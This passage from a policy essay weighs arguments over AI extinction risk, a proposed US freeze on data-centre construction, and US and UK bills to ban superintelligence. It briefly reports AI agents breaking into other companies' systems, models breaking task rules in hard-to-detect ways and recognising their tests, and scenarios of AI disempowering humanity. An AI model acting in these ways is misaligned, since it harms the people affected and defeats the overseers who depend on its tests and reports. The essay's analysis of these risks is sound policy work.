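Richards and his co-authors thus reject B but not all of D, though they imply that the effect in D is small. Their point about checkpoints even helps the opponents of data centres. If people can stop a dangerous development at the construction stage, then a halt is at least the right kind of measure, and the disagreement is about whether it is time for one.

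Dependence on people is also weaker protection than the essay suggests. Farmers depend on cattle, which has kept cattle numerous but given them no say in their future. If AI systems kept people alive as workers but permanently took control from them, that would still be an existential catastrophe. Checkpoints help only if people notice them in time and are willing to stop, and companies that compete for customers have strong reasons to keep building.

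The essay compares the concern about extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability, however small. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Someone who accepts an estimate of 10 per cent does not need an infinite penalty to take the danger seriously. The essay also suggests that most AI researchers probably consider the danger remote, because they would not want governments to control their field as they control nuclear weapons research. But some would accept such control. In September 2026, current employees of AI companies endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely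 outcome" of the current path. These endorsements weaken the essay's argument, which relied on researchers' reluctance, though they do not show what most researchers think.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacks the case for extinction more thoroughly. He breaks it into a chain of steps: AI systems improve themselves ever faster, become superintelligent and then prove lethally misaligned. He argues that nobody had observed any of these steps by November 2025. Self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had devised every major new design. Yearly spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in about five years, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 over much the same period.

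D would lose most of its support if the chain could never be completed, but El Louadi does not claim this. He grants that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration, and recommends assigning a low probability to catastrophe in the near term. His evidence counts against B and against a large near-term effect in D, but leaves D possible.

Some of that evidence was weak from the start. A test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, and leading models were already near the top of MMLU, so their yearly gains had to shrink. El Louadi also gives no source for his claim that catastrophic alignment failures have become rarer by orders of magnitude every year. Later events have weakened other parts of his case. In 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course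 On AI Regulation?* (2026) adds that research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests more capable models may break the rules of a task in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. These developments are hard to reconcile with El Louadi's description of the record as empty, though they do not amount to an intelligence explosion.

His analysis also supports part of the case for D. He considers AI self-improvement a myth and concludes that AI has progressed because people supplied enormous resources, chiefly compute. If he is right, and if a dangerous level of AI exists, reaching it would depend on compute, and withholding compute would have a large effect. Construction would then matter more to the outcome than if AI could improve itself.

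D doesn't depend on the chain El Louadi attacks, either. Even without an intelligence explosion, someone could design a lethal virus with an AI system's help, or a society could hand its decisions to obedient machines. El Louadi himself lists the concentration of power among the observable harms of AI, with four firms controlling 90 per cent of compute. If that concentration became permanent, it could contribute to a loss of human control.

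Other critics focus more on the effects of the warnings than on whether they are true. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) sets aside what the executives who warn of extinction believe. She argues that such talk is "a highly convenient way" for the industry to avoid dealing with known harms, including data centres. She can therefore oppose data centres without accepting any of the six claims, as the technology critic Paris Marx does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this "the distraction argument" and also attributes it to the philosopher David Thorstad. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru takes a similar view, and notes that some of the people who issue the warnings invest heavily in AI companies.

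The distraction argument is about priorities and does not count against D, because a true warning can still distract. It also needs evidence that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Executives' warnings filled the news in September 2026, yet data centres were still a major issue in the November elections. The Moratorium Act covers extinction, jobs and electricity bills together. The warnings may still have drawn attention away from less visible harms, such as biased software.

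In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Byline Times), Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using "unproven" extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. The firms' motives are a good reason to consult people with less to gain, but they do not make the warnings false. D is also a claim about probability, and showing that a catastrophe has become more likely does not require proving that it will happen. Ahmed's suspicion is a stronger objection to F, because a freeze on construction would leave the largest companies with the chips they already own and make it harder for others to catch up. Someone who fears the power of those companies might accept D and still doubt that a freeze would help.

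### Limits on advocates

People who campaign against data centres have to meet the same standard as their critics. The findings of the Moratorium Act, in the text published by the US Senate, cite Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction from AI as a whole to support a freeze on data centre construction. If that chance is at most 20 per cent with construction going ahead, stopping construction can lower it by at most 20 percentage points. To estimate the actual reduction, an advocate also needs an estimate of the risk that would remain if construction stopped, which the findings do not include.

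An advocate also can't treat the buildout's contribution as separate from the risk from AI and add the two together. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent and expects companies to build as planned. If the buildout raises the risk from 8 to 10 per cent, the total is still 10 per cent. Anyone who reports 12 has counted two percentage points twice, because the forecaster's figure already includes the effect of construction. The advocate could add only a danger that the original estimate left out, perhaps a nuclear war over chip factories.

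The third error is to assert A but defend only D. For example, a speaker might tell a rally that data centres themselves could exterminate humanity. When an engineer objects that their emissions are far too small, the speaker replies that more compute makes dangerous AI more likely, then returns to the original claim once the engineer has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre "motte and bailey", after castles whose defenders farmed the land below and retreated to a tower when attacked. Sanders's remark about an "existential threat" probably referred to AI, so it would be unfair to accuse him of this because of it. Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting A and claiming to have refuted D.

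### The argument for targeting systems

Opponents of a construction freeze can argue that policy should target AI systems instead, because data centres do existential harm only through systems that are misaligned or misused. That premise is not strictly true, since fear of a rival's AI could start a war and obedient systems could weaken human control. Even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the last step before a harm is not always the easiest one to control.

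American pharmacies keep the decongestant pseudoephedrine behind the counter and record who buys it, because criminals can turn it into methamphetamine. The harm comes only through the illegal drug, and nearly all buyers have a blocked nose. Governments still control the ingredient because they can watch pharmacies more easily than hidden laboratories. This approach has limits, since much of the methamphetamine production moved to Mexico, where manufacturers later switched to other ingredients.

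Compute has some advantages as a point of control. A large data centre is hard to hide, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto storage devices and carry them away. Tests of AI models may also become less reliable as the models learn to recognise them. El Louadi objects that officials cannot design rules for a superintelligence that does not exist. This objection applies less to rules for hardware, which officials can already inspect and count.

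There are also good reasons to target systems. Limiting construction would affect harmless and dangerous uses of chips alike and would take months or years to have much effect, whereas OpenAI changed how it used its chips within days.

The argument does show that supporters of hardware limits have to explain how fewer data centres would lead to safer systems or fewer dangerous ones. Even if they do, there are many options between leaving hardware alone and stopping construction. A government could let construction continue but require companies to report large chip purchases or get a licence for large training runs.

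### A freeze on buildings and two bans on systems

In September 2026, legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence itself. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

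Both proposals define superintelligence by what a system can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The British definition covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The table compares the two bans with the freeze on data centres. Its last column follows the draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the bill Sobel introduced.

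| | Data-centre moratorium (US) | Superintelligence ban (US) | Superintelligence ban (UK draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI development temporarily | Superintelligence, and AI research carried out largely by AI |
| What ends the stop | New laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres | For the temporary pause, a new federal regulator with clear rules in place | Nothing specified |
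| Role of compute | The main target, with a ban on hardware exports | Export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad | Monitoring of large suppliers |
| Penalties | No prison terms, but future permits could depend on compliance | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Up to life in prison, and fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

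The freeze and the bans rest on much the same account of how a catastrophe would happen. Casar said that superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" could kill vast numbers of people, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. These are the familiar routes of misuse and misalignment. The Moratorium Act's extinction warning is also about AI.

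Sanders supports both measures, which suggests that they don't depend on rival theories of the danger. In December he cited the danger of the technology when he defended stopping data centre construction, even if it caused a recession. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him saying that the companies should have considered this before investing in a technology that their own leaders say "could be very dangerous".

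The choice between the measures therefore depends on what would prevent a catastrophe, and their supporters can disagree about that even if they agree about what would cause one. F is still a causal claim, but it is about how companies and governments would respond to a law, and evidence about how dangerous AI is cannot settle that.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, fears extinction as much as any supporter of the freeze, but he argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" to reduce the threat. Sanders, by contrast, told the Associated Press that it does not take a genius to say "slow it down". Miotti's view gives him reason to reject F for a freeze that only delays superintelligence. He may also have to reject D, at least over a long period, because a buildout that only brought the same catastrophe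 forward would not make it more probable.

Miotti's claim is probably too strong. Delay could help if researchers used the time to make systems safer or governments used it to agree on a ban. Miotti himself expects that governments could agree quickly once they understand the danger.

Miotti wants Western countries to use their control over chips and compute to verify an international ban. The draft bill takes a similar approach at home by requiring the minister to list compute as a "precursor resource". Large suppliers chosen by the minister would have to record who receives compute, how much and, where known, what it is for. Suppliers of any size would have to report a suspicion that someone was using their compute for an offence under the act. This section of the bill sets no limit on how much compute anyone may have, so it is closer to the pharmacy's register of pseudoephedrine than to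 a ban on decongestants.

A ban that applies only to finished systems may come too late, because a developer might not know what a system can do until after training it. This is probably why ControlAI's draft also restricts improvements in four skills treated as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Before setting precautions for developers, the minister would have to explain to Parliament how each one should reduce the risk, and review that explanation at least every six months. The Moratorium Act requires no comparable explanation or review for a freeze on construction. Its 20-megawatt threshold is much easier to check than a system's ability to manipulate people, but is a much weaker indicator of danger.

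The American ban could create an overhang, because its official summary describes a temporary pause on advanced AI but does not mention data centres. The Moratorium Act would limit the overhang but would let training continue at existing sites. Passing both would close these gaps within the United States, but neither could stop a rival country from building its own chips and systems.

Neither ban will easily become law. The Los Angeles Times described the American bill's prospects as poor while Republicans controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers. Democrats have since won both, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". In Britain, Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'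 AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security. A government can therefore take the danger seriously enough to consider acting and still reject both a ban on superintelligence and a freeze on data centres.
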